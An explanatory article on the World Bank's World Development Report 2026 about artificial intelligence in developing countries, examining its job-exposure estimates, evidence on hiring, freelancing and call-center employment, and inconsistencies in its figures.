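# The World Bank's World Development Report 2026 on artificial intelligence in developing economies

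## The report, who wrote it and its central argument

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 August 2026, examines what artificial intelligence (AI) means for low- and middle-income countries, which the Bank also calls developing countries. The Bank is an international institution that lends to poorer countries and advises their governments. The World Development Report is its flagship research publication, and each edition since the first in 1978 has covered one theme. At the launch, the World Bank (2026) argued that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that their governments act quickly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. These conditions matter because the same gaps kept many of these countries from gaining much from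 earlier digital technologies.

### Authors and authority

Gaurav Nayyar, an economist at the Bank, directed the work with a core team of thirteen. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, gave overall guidance and signed the foreword. The economists Susan Athey of Stanford and Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago served as academic leads. Akcigit's role ended on 30 June 2026, five weeks before publication.

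An advisory panel of ten also gave suggestions. Its members included the ministers for digital affairs of Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Nigeria, senior officials from India and South Korea, Google's head of public policy and the chief executive of Amini, a Kenyan AI company. The World Bank also thanks Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Alibaba and Tencent for their input. Most of these firms would profit if developing countries bought more AI, which is a reason to check the evidence for each claim carefully but hardly a reason to dismiss it. The separate academic committee also included at least one prominent critic of AI marketing, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*.

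The report is not formally binding, and a government that follows its advice is not promised a loan for doing so. According to a disclaimer at the front, the findings do not necessarily reflect the views of the Bank, its Executive Directors or the governments they represent, and the Bank does not guarantee the accuracy of the data. The series carries weight because the chief economist puts his name to it, staff across the Bank comment on drafts in a formal review, and few other bodies can survey firms and ministries in so many countries at once. The team used language models from several companies to label unstructured data and the Bank's in-house chatbot to help shorten and clarify drafts, with staff checking the output.

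### Which countries, and why now

Every July the World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person, converted to dollars by its Atlas method, which smooths out swings in exchange rates. A country's group can affect its access to aid and cheap loans, according to the Bank's *Understanding country income*. In the year to June 2026, low-income countries were those with up to $1,135 a person, lower-middle-income up to $4,495, upper-middle-income up to $13,935, and high-income above that. The Bank adjusts these lines each year for inflation. Since July 2026 the upper-middle-income group has started at $4,636. Jordan crossed that line after its statisticians revised the national accounts, The Jordan Times reported in *Jordan reclassified as upper-middle-income economy by World Bank*.

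Developing countries are those in the bottom three income groups, which include both Burundi and China. The Bank's publications give different figures for their total population, with 6.8 billion in the overview and 5.6 billion in the catalogue entry for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The larger number is almost certainly right, because the world has a little over 8.2 billion people and about 1.4 billion of them live in high-income countries, which leaves roughly 6.8 billion. A total of 5.6 billion would mean leaving out a country the size of China or India, and both are still in the group.

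The World Bank presents AI as a rare piece of good news in a bad period. In the launch statement, it says developing economies are growing at their weakest average rate in three decades. In his foreword, Gill cites a 75-year low, but in "development progress", a looser concept than growth. He also warns that Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century, which suggests that countries that adopt a new technology late can be held back for two hundred years.

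AI is reaching lower-income countries sooner than earlier technologies did. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach them, electricity 40, and computers and the internet 20. Within six months of the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic. But they have several times the population of rich countries, so their use per person was much lighter. The World Bank also reports that by April 2025 nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had started using ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries.

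### The argument from scarce expertise

The report's argument starts from a shortage of trained workers, such as doctors and teachers. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, compared with 16.7 worldwide. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with 15 in high-income countries. Training enough people to close such gaps can take generations.

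Earlier machines were little help here. Robots took over routine manual work and computers took over routine mental work because programmers could write down the rules for both. It is much harder to write down rules for how an agricultural adviser in rural Kenya identifies a crop disease from a farmer's description and a blurry photograph. AI models learn patterns from examples instead, and can make much the same kind of probabilistic judgment. The World Bank therefore infers that AI adds to the effective supply of expertise, and that the effect should be largest where expertise is scarcest.

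It can do so in several ways. AI may take over the more expert tasks within an occupation, which lets people with less training enter it. The Bank cites studies of customer support, professional writing and software development as evidence, but adds in an endnote that easier entry pushes wages down if demand for the work does not grow. AI may also move a task to a neighboring occupation, so that a lower-level health worker screens medical images that previously needed a specialist. Or it may make people better at what they already do without changing the division of labor, as when a teacher uses it to plan lessons and give quicker feedback.

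AI can help workers when it provides something they lack, but it can hurt them when it does what they already do. In 2023 researchers gave Kenyan maize farmers a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about planting, pests and soil. Until then, government advisers had handled such questions on occasional visits. At about the same time, AI had begun to look up accounts and do standard troubleshooting in place of customer service staff at an Indian outsourcing firm. The Bank expects the Kenyan situation to be more common in developing countries, where it considers 4.5 percent of jobs open to automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries.

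The phrase "a decade instead of a century" comes from comparing two speeds. A country needs generations to educate enough doctors and agronomists, while an adapted AI tool can reach millions of people as soon as they have a phone that can run it. The claim is about how fast expertise can spread, not a forecast of national income, and it depends on the assumption that expertise is what is in short supply. A correct diagnosis does little for a patient whose clinic has no medicine, and physicians per head measures only one shortage among many.

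It matters, too, which AI is meant. The Bank distinguishes three kinds:

- **Predictive AI** forecasts outcomes or assigns scores from data, such as a crop yield or a borrower's credit risk.
- **Generative AI** produces text, images, audio or code, usually in answer to a typed request. ChatGPT is an example.
- **Agentic AI** plans and carries out a series of steps toward a goal, using software or web search along the way.

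Gill's advice is more cautious than the opening of his foreword suggests. The foreword opens with knowledge that reaches people through a text message or a voice call, which suggests nurses and farmers using generative AI. A few pages later, Gill recommends predictive AI in back-office functions over generative AI at the front line. The World Bank acknowledges on its web page for the report that the gains already visible in public services come largely from predictive AI.

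### Three factors and three paths

The Bank treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. According to the Bank, three factors determine the value of such a technology to a developing country. The first is *capabilities*, meaning the expert tasks just described.

*Concentration* refers to the small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, that make the most advanced models and control the chips and data centers behind them. Everyone else risks depending on technology they do not control, but the concentration also saves them money. The largest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and a start-up elsewhere can build on the resulting models without paying for that infrastructure itself. Prices for a given level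 of ability have also fallen steeply. Processing a million tokens (word fragments) with a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later, according to figures the World Bank quotes.

*Complements* are the things AI needs to be useful. Some are analog, such as electricity, internet access, skills and working institutions, and others are digital, chiefly data and computing power. Poor countries tend to be short of both kinds, and both take time to build. Even with them, organizations may take years to change how they work. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they benefited from electric power, and the Bank expects something similar with AI.

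Three paths follow from the factors. *Adopting* means using existing tools unchanged. *Adapting* means fitting them to local languages, laws and conditions, as the developers of SEA-LION have done for Southeast Asian languages. *Advancing* means building frontier models, the most capable of their time, and the infrastructure that runs them. Each path requires more money and skill than the one before. Gill wants adaptation to be the main path, because imported tools often fit badly and most developing countries cannot afford to compete at the frontier.

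It is unclear what the last path includes. The Bank defines advancing as work at the frontier, but its examples include InkubaLM, a small model that the company Lelapa AI trained from scratch in five African languages and that is nowhere near the frontier. A government that takes "advance" to mean building its own model, rather than one of the world's best, might reasonably attempt it much sooner than the Bank's sequence implies.

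### The evidence

The Bank collected a good deal of new material for this edition, and its coverage is uneven.

| Source | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business survey | 3,813 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States | Only formal firms with at least five employees |
| Government survey | Replies from 60 of the 129 economies approached | Officials describe their own governments |
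| Procurement data | About 6.1 million public contracts, which the AI model GPT-5 sorted by type | Contracts may miss uses of AI that no one bought separately |

The limit on the business survey is the most serious of these. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of workers are in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, so the survey leaves out much of the economy that the World Bank most hopes AI will help. None of the six developing countries in the survey is low-income. The government survey includes 12 low-income countries among the 57 that completed its core questions.

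Alongside the surveys, the Bank commissioned background papers on subjects from hiring in China to national AI strategies. Members of the core team co-wrote several of them, so when the main text cites a background paper, it is often citing its own authors. A week after the launch, the team released its data and code where the license allowed. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) sets out the sources and steps chapter by chapter, and a separate analytics team at the Bank reran the calculations. Outsiders can repeat many of them, but not all from the raw data, because the web-traffic figures behind the ChatGPT comparisons belong to a commercial supplier, Semrush, and the data on how far AI could do or assist each job came under a license that forbids redistribution.

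### Earlier reports and the concept note

Two earlier editions covered related topics. *Digital Dividends* (2016) found that digital technologies had spread fast, but that many developing countries missed the full economic and social benefits because they lacked what it called analog complements. *Data for Better Lives* (2021) found that much of the value of data in developing countries was still untapped. The 2026 report keeps the idea of analog complements and adds digital ones. It cites both editions as lessons to heed, but they are also the best argument against its optimism, because both found that a technology had spread without producing most of the expected gains. The 2026 report argues that AI is different because it supplies a missing skill directly, whereas computers and databases needed skilled users. That is plausible for some tasks, but it doesn't address the lack of electricity.

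The concept note for the 2026 edition, the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, was more guarded than the published report. It had a neutral title and a section headed "AI may deliver slowly on its promise for development". Its introduction set out the hopes for AI but warned that "such optimism should not be unbridled", because AI's heavy demands for computing power, data and skills could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. It listed the dominance of a few large companies among the dangers, without noting that others could build cheaply on their work. The note planned the policy chapters around entrepreneurs, education and trust, but the published version organizes them around governments as enablers, users and regulators of AI.

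By August 2026 the World Bank had changed the report's title to *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, and in a heading on its web page it told readers to "be optimistic". The report itself keeps much of the earlier caution. In the introduction to the first part, the Bank writes that the evidence warrants "neither unbridled optimism nor pervasive pessimism", and in the overview it concedes that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth, creating more and better jobs or improving services at scale "is hard to find".

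## How many jobs generative AI could automate or assist

Generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in developing countries, doing the work in a person's place, according to the World Bank. It could augment another 16.2%, helping people who still do the job. In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2% of jobs and augment 18.7%.

The report's argument depends more on the ratio of jobs AI might assist to jobs it might take over than on either figure alone. In developing countries, AI might assist 3.6 jobs for every one it might take over, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries. This is why Gill writes in the foreword that poorer countries have more to gain from AI and less to fear.

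All four figures measure exposure, meaning how far AI could do or assist the tasks in a job, whether or not anyone uses it. The launch statement went further, describing some jobs as "at risk" and saying AI could "meaningfully" boost productivity in others, although the 16.2 percent figure is not based on measurements of productivity. The figures come from *Disruption without Dividend?* by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), a background paper published by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work.

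### From tasks to a percentage

Researchers get from a list of tasks to a national percentage in five steps:

1. They split each occupation into tasks. The ILO's standard classification has 436 occupations, and its documentation lists 3,123 tasks for them, or about seven each.
2. They score each task by how feasible it would be for generative AI to do it.
3. They average the scores within each occupation and note how widely they vary.
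4. They choose a cutoff above which an occupation counts as exposed.
5. They add up the share of a country's workers who are in exposed occupations.

The scores behind the World Bank's figures come from an index that the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, published in May 2025. The index started from Polish data on what people do at work, with nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments, according to Harrington's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. International experts then discussed the scores over several rounds. The team used these judgments to build an AI assistant that predicted scores for the tasks in the ILO's own classification, so the scores for a clerk in Malawi are an AI model's extrapolation from what people thought about jobs in Poland.

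A small example shows how the arithmetic works. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Accounts clerk | Score | Market trader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices | 0.8 | Keep accounts | 0.7 |
| Draft payment reminders | 0.8 | Order stock | 0.5 |
| Reconcile balances | 0.7 | Set prices | 0.5 |
| Prepare monthly summaries | 0.7 | Serve customers | 0.2 |
| File paper receipts | 0.5 | Carry and shelve goods | 0.1 |
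| Average | 0.70 | Average | 0.40 |

The clerk's scores are all fairly high, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.11, so AI could plausibly take over most of the job. The trader's scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.22, because AI could keep the accounts but a person would still have to carry the goods.

Suppose a poor country has 5 clerks and 30 traders among every 100 workers, a rich country has 15 of each, and everyone else's job scores below 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, only the clerks count as exposed, which is 5 percent of workers in the poor country and 15 percent in the rich one. With a cutoff of 0.35, the traders count too, and the shares rise to 35 and 30 percent. The poor country then looks more exposed than the rich one, although neither the jobs nor the scores have changed.

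### Where to draw the line

Gmyrek's *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* charts the index's six groups of occupations: not exposed, minimal exposure, and Gradients 1 to 4. Occupations in Gradient 1 have a fairly low average exposure score, but their scores vary a lot between tasks. Those in Gradient 4 score high on nearly all tasks. The World Bank counts occupations in Gradients 1 to 4 as exposed, which is about a quarter of all occupations.

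*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga et al. 2024), a study for the International Monetary Fund, counts the top half of occupations, rather than the top quarter as the World Bank does, and reports much higher shares of employment. Nothing about AI itself makes either cutoff the better choice. The World Bank acknowledges in an endnote that the cutoff explains the gap, and that its own index gives comparable shares when the cutoff is set at the median occupation.

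The World Bank treats jobs with high exposure to AI as more likely to be automated and jobs with medium exposure as more likely to be augmented. A job therefore counts as one that AI would help largely because AI cannot yet do enough of it. As models improve, jobs could move from the augmentation group (16.2 percent) to the automation group (4.5 percent) even if the jobs themselves don't change.

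The Bank also seems to set its threshold for automation fairly low. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez 2025), which summarizes the ILO's results, reports that about 25 percent of workers worldwide are in occupations with some exposure and 3.3 percent are in the highest category. A world average should fall between the figures for developing and rich countries, but 3.3 percent is below both the Bank's 4.5 percent for developing countries and its 14.2 percent for rich ones. So unless the samples of countries differ a great deal, the Bank's automation group must include occupations below the ILO's highest category.

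The country coverage also has gaps. The World Bank's chart covers 137 countries, 17 of them low-income. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, the ILO edition of the study covers 135 countries with about two-thirds of global employment. The missing third is more workers than China has. The World Bank describes the results for each income group as averages across countries but does not explain in its chart notes whether larger countries count for more.

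#### The foreword's different numbers

Gill's foreword puts the share of jobs "susceptible to AI automation" at less than a tenth in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones. The 4.5 percent figure for developing economies is consistent with this, though "less than a tenth" is an odd way to describe it, but the 14.2 percent figure for high-income economies is well below a third. The foreword cites no source, and no single definition in the main text produces both of its figures.

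The closest match for "more than a third" is the 32.9 percent of jobs in high-income countries exposed to either automation or augmentation, which chapter 4 rounds to about one-third. The same total for developing countries is 20.7 percent, well over a tenth. The foreword may be comparing automation in poor countries with total exposure in rich ones, or its figures may come from a draft that used another cutoff. Either way, the automation figures to quote are 4.5 percent for developing countries and 14.2 percent for high-income ones, since they can be traced to a study. The foreword's other claim, that AI could enhance one in six jobs in developing economies, matches the 16.2 percent figure for augmentation.

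### Rival indices

Two other widely used indices start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Edward Felten and colleagues matched the abilities that each occupation requires to ten areas of AI, such as language modeling and image recognition. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judge whether a language model could help do each task as well as a person in less than half the time. The World Bank checked how closely these indices correlate with the 2025 ILO-NASK index, where a correlation of 1 means that two indices move together perfectly.

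| Index | Correlation with ILO-NASK 2025 |
|---|---|
| ILO's earlier index, 2023 | 0.91 |
| Eloundou, scored by GPT-4 | 0.85 |
| Eloundou, scored by people | 0.83 |
| Felten, language models | 0.78 |
| Felten, image recognition | 0.65 |

These correlations are high for indices built from different data on two continents, which suggests that the broad ranking of occupations is sound. They don't help determine the cutoff above which a job counts as exposed, because two researchers can rank jobs identically by exposure and still disagree about whether a tenth or half of them are exposed.

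Estimates for Latin America show the same pattern. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) quotes ILO and World Bank figures showing that generative AI could have some effect on 26 to 38 percent of jobs there, but that only 2 to 5 percent face a serious risk of automation. These estimates come from the same two institutions, so they are not independent support. Still, the automation share stays small while the total varies by 12 percentage points, which suggests that the low automation figure is the more reliable part of the headline.

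Outsiders can do a rough version of the calculation. *The Jagged Global Economy*, a 2026 study, combined the ILO's exposure scores with its employment statistics for 141 countries. Covering that many countries required using 40 broad occupational categories instead of the full 436. The average for a broad category can hide a highly exposed occupation among several with little exposure.

### Why poorer countries score lower

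Poorer countries score lower on exposure to generative AI mainly because fewer of their people work in offices. Exposure is highest in information technology, finance, business services and clerical work, which employ far fewer people in developing countries than farming, small shops and manual trades do. *Nine Raters, One Index*, a 2025 study, ranked workers in Britain by exposure. On average, higher managers and professionals were at the 69th percentile, while machine operatives and workers in elementary and customer service jobs were at the 14th.

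A country's exposure to AI depends on its mix of jobs. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) applied several exposure indices to a sample of about 449,000 people in India. Their average score was 0.69 standard deviations below that of the average occupation on Felten's index and 0.53 below on Eloundou's. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* notes that in Latin America, formal employees are much more exposed than informal workers to both automation and augmentation.

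The same job title can also involve different work in different countries. The World Bank compared tasks within occupations across 46 countries and found that information technology professionals, for example, do more analytical work and less routine manual work in rich countries than in developing ones. It infers that workers in poorer countries may lack the skills for the more analytical parts of these jobs, but employers there may also organize the work differently. If programmers in a poor country spend more of the day on equipment and less on code, a global score for programmers overstates how much of their work AI could automate or assist.

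Few countries have anything as detailed as O\*NET, the US database of occupations, so researchers estimate exposure to AI from skill surveys such as the World Bank's STEP program. STEP and the equivalent survey for richer countries together yield exposure rates for only 53 countries, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The STEP rounds that the Bank used date from 2012 to 2016, well before workers began using AI chatbots.

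A more basic problem with using these scores to support the report's argument is that they may capture little of the benefits the World Bank cares about most. Its favorite examples are farmers who get advice on planting and small traders who get help with their accounts. It argues in chapter 1 that such people make complex decisions every day about what to plant, where to buy supplies and when to sell. But an index that averages over all the tasks in a job tends to give farmers low scores, because most of their tasks are physical. A farmer who doubles her income because of a better weather forecast might not be counted in the 16.2 percent, especially as the forecast would come from predictive AI, which the index leaves out.

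### From exposure to use

High exposure makes use more likely but does not guarantee it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke 2026) found that exposure strongly predicted which workers in 35 European countries used generative AI. But only 12 percent of workers used it for their jobs, and the share ranged from under 3 percent to about a quarter across countries. Differences between workplaces and countries also affected uptake. The gap between exposure and use is likely to be wider in developing countries, which trail richer countries by much more in ChatGPT use than in exposure.

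Poor internet access limits AI assistance more than automation. A company can automate a call center as long as its own connection works, but AI can help a teacher only if the teacher can get online. In Latin America, about 17 million jobs that could become more productive with AI belong to people without adequate digital access, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*. Gmyrek and colleagues also find that the digital divide makes the effects lopsided, which they describe in their title as "disruption without dividend." On this view, the favorable ratio of 3.6 to 1 is a best case, because developing countries could lose the exposed office jobs and still miss much of AI's help for other workers.

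The scores also leave out price. An employer will replace a clerk only if the software and someone to supervise it cost less than the clerk. Low wages therefore protect some exposed workers for a while, but the steep fall in AI prices is weakening that protection.

The indices also treat jobs as fixed lists of tasks. The World Bank points out that AI may create new tasks, so its figures might understate how much AI could complement workers. The figures might also understate automation, because AI has improved since the ILO published its scores in May 2025. According to the Bank, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months. On that trend, it would have doubled twice by the time the report came out in August 2026.

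Scoring also involves judgment. *Nine Raters, One Index* builds its index nine times, once from each of nine AI raters, to carry the raters' disagreements through to the final estimates. All nine raters put physical strength and physical stamina last, at 43rd and 44th in the list of work activities.

### Manual work and robots

That agreement is reasonable for a chatbot, which cannot do physical work. But the low exposure of developing countries depends on it, and the World Bank tests what would happen if it no longer held. Its scenarios run to 2035 and cover a smaller set of 48 countries, where exposure in low- and middle-income countries starts at about half that in high-income ones.

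| Scenario for 2035 | Assumption | Exposed jobs in low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress | Each year, 2.5 percent of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed | 25 percent |
| Moderate progress with structural change | As above, and employment shifts toward high-skill services | Just over 30 percent |
| Advanced progress | Each year, 10 percent of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed | More than 50 percent |

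In the advanced scenario, AI spreads to routine manual work, and three-quarters of all occupations become exposed, including many in farming and manufacturing. The Bank considers moderate progress the most likely, which would raise the share of exposed occupations from about 25 to about 42 percent by 2035. Cazzaniga and colleagues already count half as exposed, so the choice of cutoff can affect the estimate more than ten years of technical progress.

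In the middle scenario, exposure rises partly because countries develop and more of their people take office jobs. Low exposure is to some extent a result of poverty, and exposure will rise if a government succeeds in creating better jobs.

The World Bank concludes from these scenarios that the speed of adoption matters more than technical progress, because rapid progress would raise exposure only fourfold by 2035, while rapid adoption would raise use almost twentyfold. This comparison is weak because a share can grow twentyfold only if it starts below 5 percent, so the larger multiple mostly reflects how few people use AI now.

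The advanced scenario assumes breakthroughs in physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots. In chapter 1, the World Bank describes robots that detect and respond to real-world conditions as the next frontier for AI.

Engineers have already tried using language models to control robots. The exposure indices rate manual tasks low on the assumption that generative AI handles only text, images and code. If a general-purpose language model can also operate a body, even clumsily, generative AI may eventually do some of that manual work.

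Farm laborers are not necessarily about to lose their jobs. Fields and markets are far less orderly than production lines, and robots cost too much to buy and repair to be a good bargain where wages are low. Factory workers in middle-income countries have more reason to worry, because their work is repetitive, their surroundings are predictable, and their employers can better afford the machines. For them, the 4.5 percent figure reflects what chatbots could do in 2025, so it would be a mistake to plan the next decade around it.

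## What has happened to jobs so far

Generative AI has had little measurable effect on overall employment in developing countries, but it seems to have reduced hiring in some of their better office jobs, especially those that serve foreign clients. Most of the evidence comes from job advertisements, which show how many people employers want to hire but not how many they have let go.

### How AI can raise or lower employment

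The World Bank distinguishes three effects of AI on employment:

- **Displacement:** AI does tasks that workers used to do, so employers need fewer people.
- **Reinstatement:** AI creates new tasks for people, such as checking a chatbot's answers.
- **Productivity:** AI makes a product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and employers need more people for the tasks that AI can't do.

A call center shows how these can offset one another. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the output of customer support agents by 15 percent. A center with 100 agents could then handle the same number of calls with 87, or keep all 100 if it had 15 percent more calls. If wages are its only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, its price falls by 13 percent. Employment therefore holds up only if the lower price brings in at least 15 percent more calls. Economists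 describe demand that responds this strongly as having a price elasticity of at least 1.

Worldwide demand for call centers probably isn't very elastic, since people don't phone their bank more often when the bank pays less per call. But a single country can win a lot of business from call centers elsewhere by charging less or offering better service.

### Job advertisements after ChatGPT

The broadest study of these effects is a World Bank background paper by Jingyun Huang and three colleagues. They used 555 million online job advertisements from 84 countries, from early 2021 to mid-2025, according to *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), a summary by AMRO, an economic research office in Singapore. They ranked occupations by how easily AI could replace the people in them, then compared advertisements for the more replaceable half with those for the rest, before and after the release of ChatGPT in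 November 2022.

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession. Rising interest rates may have hurt some occupations more than others, so the team also adjusted for how sensitive each occupation was to monetary policy.

In high-income countries, job advertisements for the more replaceable occupations fell by 5.8 percent relative to the others, and the gap grew over time. In developing countries, the gap was much smaller and statistically insignificant, so the true effect could be zero or a modest loss that the data are too noisy to detect. Online advertisements are a poor guide to hiring in places where most people find work through relatives and acquaintances, and the World Bank acknowledges that its data don't fully represent developing countries.

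AMRO reports that among countries with similar incomes, job displacement was larger in those with more generative AI use, more schooling, better English and greater specialization in digital services trade. The World Bank concludes that low AI adoption has protected developing countries so far, but it also advises their governments to promote AI use and improve skills. Following that advice should weaken the protection. India and the Philippines already have large digital service industries and many English speakers, and losses there could easily go unnoticed in an average across all developing countries.

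#### China

The World Bank reports that a study of Chinese job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 found "nontrivial" displacement. Entry-level jobs, high-wage positions and highly educated workers were most affected, particularly in larger and richer cities. The Bank gives no percentage, and its endnote cites *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* by Liu, Wang and Yu, which uses American rather than Chinese advertisements. The Bank probably meant to cite *Now Hiring* by Lixing Li and colleagues, a study of Chinese firms that is among the Bank's background papers.

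Recruiters in China describe a similar change. Caixin Global (2026) quotes a vice president of Zhaopin, a large recruitment site, who said that openings in editing and customer service had shrunk since ChatGPT's release while AI-related hiring had surged. These trends have no comparison group, so a weak economy could account for part of the decline.

#### South Asia

A 2025 World Bank study found that generative AI had reduced monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations it could most readily replace. The 2026 report also quotes the study's estimate of a 1.6 percent fall in job postings. This second figure is the estimated effect of moving from fairly low exposure to AI (the 25th percentile) to fairly high exposure (the 75th), although the Bank's wording suggests that it is a fall in total hiring.

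The sample covered 196,202 firms. Hiring slowed more at the local branches of multinationals than at firms that served only South Asian customers. Suppliers to foreign companies were also affected. The Bank attributes the difference to how easily multinationals can move automated work from one country to another, and adds that local firms may have been slower to adopt AI.

### Growth in the exposed sectors

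The World Bank also finds that the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in developing countries between 2012 and 2023, while the least exposed quarter of sectors lost about 4 percentage points. This offers limited reassurance about generative AI, because almost all of that period came before ChatGPT, and people were already leaving farms for shops and offices for other reasons.

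Even small losses in these sectors would matter. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up to export services in a region where youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30 percent in some countries. A graduate there who can't get a service center job may have few other chances of formal work.

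The Bank uses a simulation of Poland's economy to study effects that no one can yet observe. The model divides what firms use into "hardware" (physical labor and machines) and "software" (human thinking and AI). AI can replace people in the software part and make the hardware more productive. In routine office roles, automation can lower both employment and wages, while augmentation raises the wages of people who still do something better than AI.

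In the simulation, Poland's economy grows, and the effect on employment depends largely on how easily workers can move to other occupations and sectors. This result follows from how the model works and is not evidence of what AI has done. Poland is also a high-income country in the European Union, so its workers probably have more jobs to move to than workers in Jordan or Kenya.

### Freelancers and outsourcing

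Outsourcing has let many people in developing countries get formal office jobs without emigrating. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* describes how, in the 1980s and 1990s, multinationals kept complex work in rich countries and moved routine work to places such as India and the Philippines. They did so largely because wages were lower there, a reason that disappears if software can do the routine work for even less.

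Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, tested this with records from January 2022 to December 2024 from a large freelance platform. Its clients are mostly in the United States, Australia and Britain, its freelancers are mostly in developing countries, and 91 percent of its transactions cross a border. They asked a GPT model 100 times how well AI could do the work behind each of more than 2,700 skills, and averaged the answers. They then compared demand for skills more and less exposed to AI before and after ChatGPT's release.

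For a skill with average exposure to AI, the number of contracts going to freelancers in developing countries fell by 34 percent, and their total value by 43 percent, relative to a skill with no exposure. Freelancers in developed countries saw no such decline.

One of the slides puts the fall in value at 53 percent, which seems to be a change in the logarithm of value reported as a percentage without conversion. The estimated coefficient is −0.82 and average exposure is 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the logarithm changes by their product, −0.53. Since e<sup>−0.53</sup> is about 0.59, the fall is about 41 percent, close to the 43 percent that the researchers give elsewhere.

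Some of the exposure scores are strange. COBOL, an old programming language, ranks with soldering and asbestos removal among the skills hardest to automate, although language models can write it. Defunct products such as Google Wave also score low. If clients had already stopped buying many of the low-exposure skills, those skills are a poor benchmark for the rest.

The losses were also uneven, falling mostly on freelancers who stopped getting work altogether. In a skill of average exposure, the number of active freelancers fell by 35 percent. Those who continued had 37 percent fewer contracts, but the average contract was worth 41 percent more, so their earnings did not change significantly. The top 1 percent of freelancers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points.

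Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar found no measurable effect of AI on the offshoring of services in *Artificial Intelligence and International Trade in Services* (2026), a background paper that uses American evidence. An earlier study by Katherine Stapleton and Layla O'Kane found that AI increased offshoring, but it was published in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Freelance work may just be affected sooner than larger contracts. A small business can stop buying translations the day it starts using a chatbot, but a bank with a long contract for a thousand call center agents has to wait and test a replacement first. If so, the decline on the platform is an early sign of what will happen to larger contracts. However, big clients may keep outsourcing because they are paying for security and someone to hold responsible, which a freelancer rarely provides.

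### Fewer call center workers, but more in the Philippines

Call centers have the most jobs to lose of any part of the industry. Worldwide, they employed 5.3 percent fewer people in 2026 than at their peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October. Employment fell from a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, after no such falls in the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The decline began in high-income countries and has steepened.

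The timing alone does not prove that AI is responsible, but Revelio Labs also compared call center employment with other white-collar employment in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, call center employment has stalled or declined while other white-collar employment has kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent.

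Yet the Philippines, where call centers are a major employer, is still adding jobs. Its contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan. The wider outsourcing industry, which includes information technology, employed about 1.9 million, so the World Bank's figure of 1.3 million for Philippine outsourcing looks out of date.

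Both trends can happen at once. Suppose an American bank has 100 agents at home and 100 in Manila, and a chatbot takes over a fifth of the work, so the bank now needs only 160 agents. It might cut most of its expensive staff at home and send some of their remaining calls to Manila.

| Agents | United States | Philippines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After the chatbot | 50 | 110 | 160 |

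AI can also make it easier to send work abroad. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. It also quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks something similar may now be happening with labor. If AI helps agents in Manila understand customers and find answers, their employers can take on calls that clients used to handle in their own countries.

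This can't be the whole explanation, because Revelio Labs finds weakness in middle-income countries too. Some of them may be gaining at the expense of others. South Africa's industry added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*). Jamaica is trying to win back 10,000 outsourcing jobs (Sharma, 2026, *QA*), though AI may not be why it lost them.

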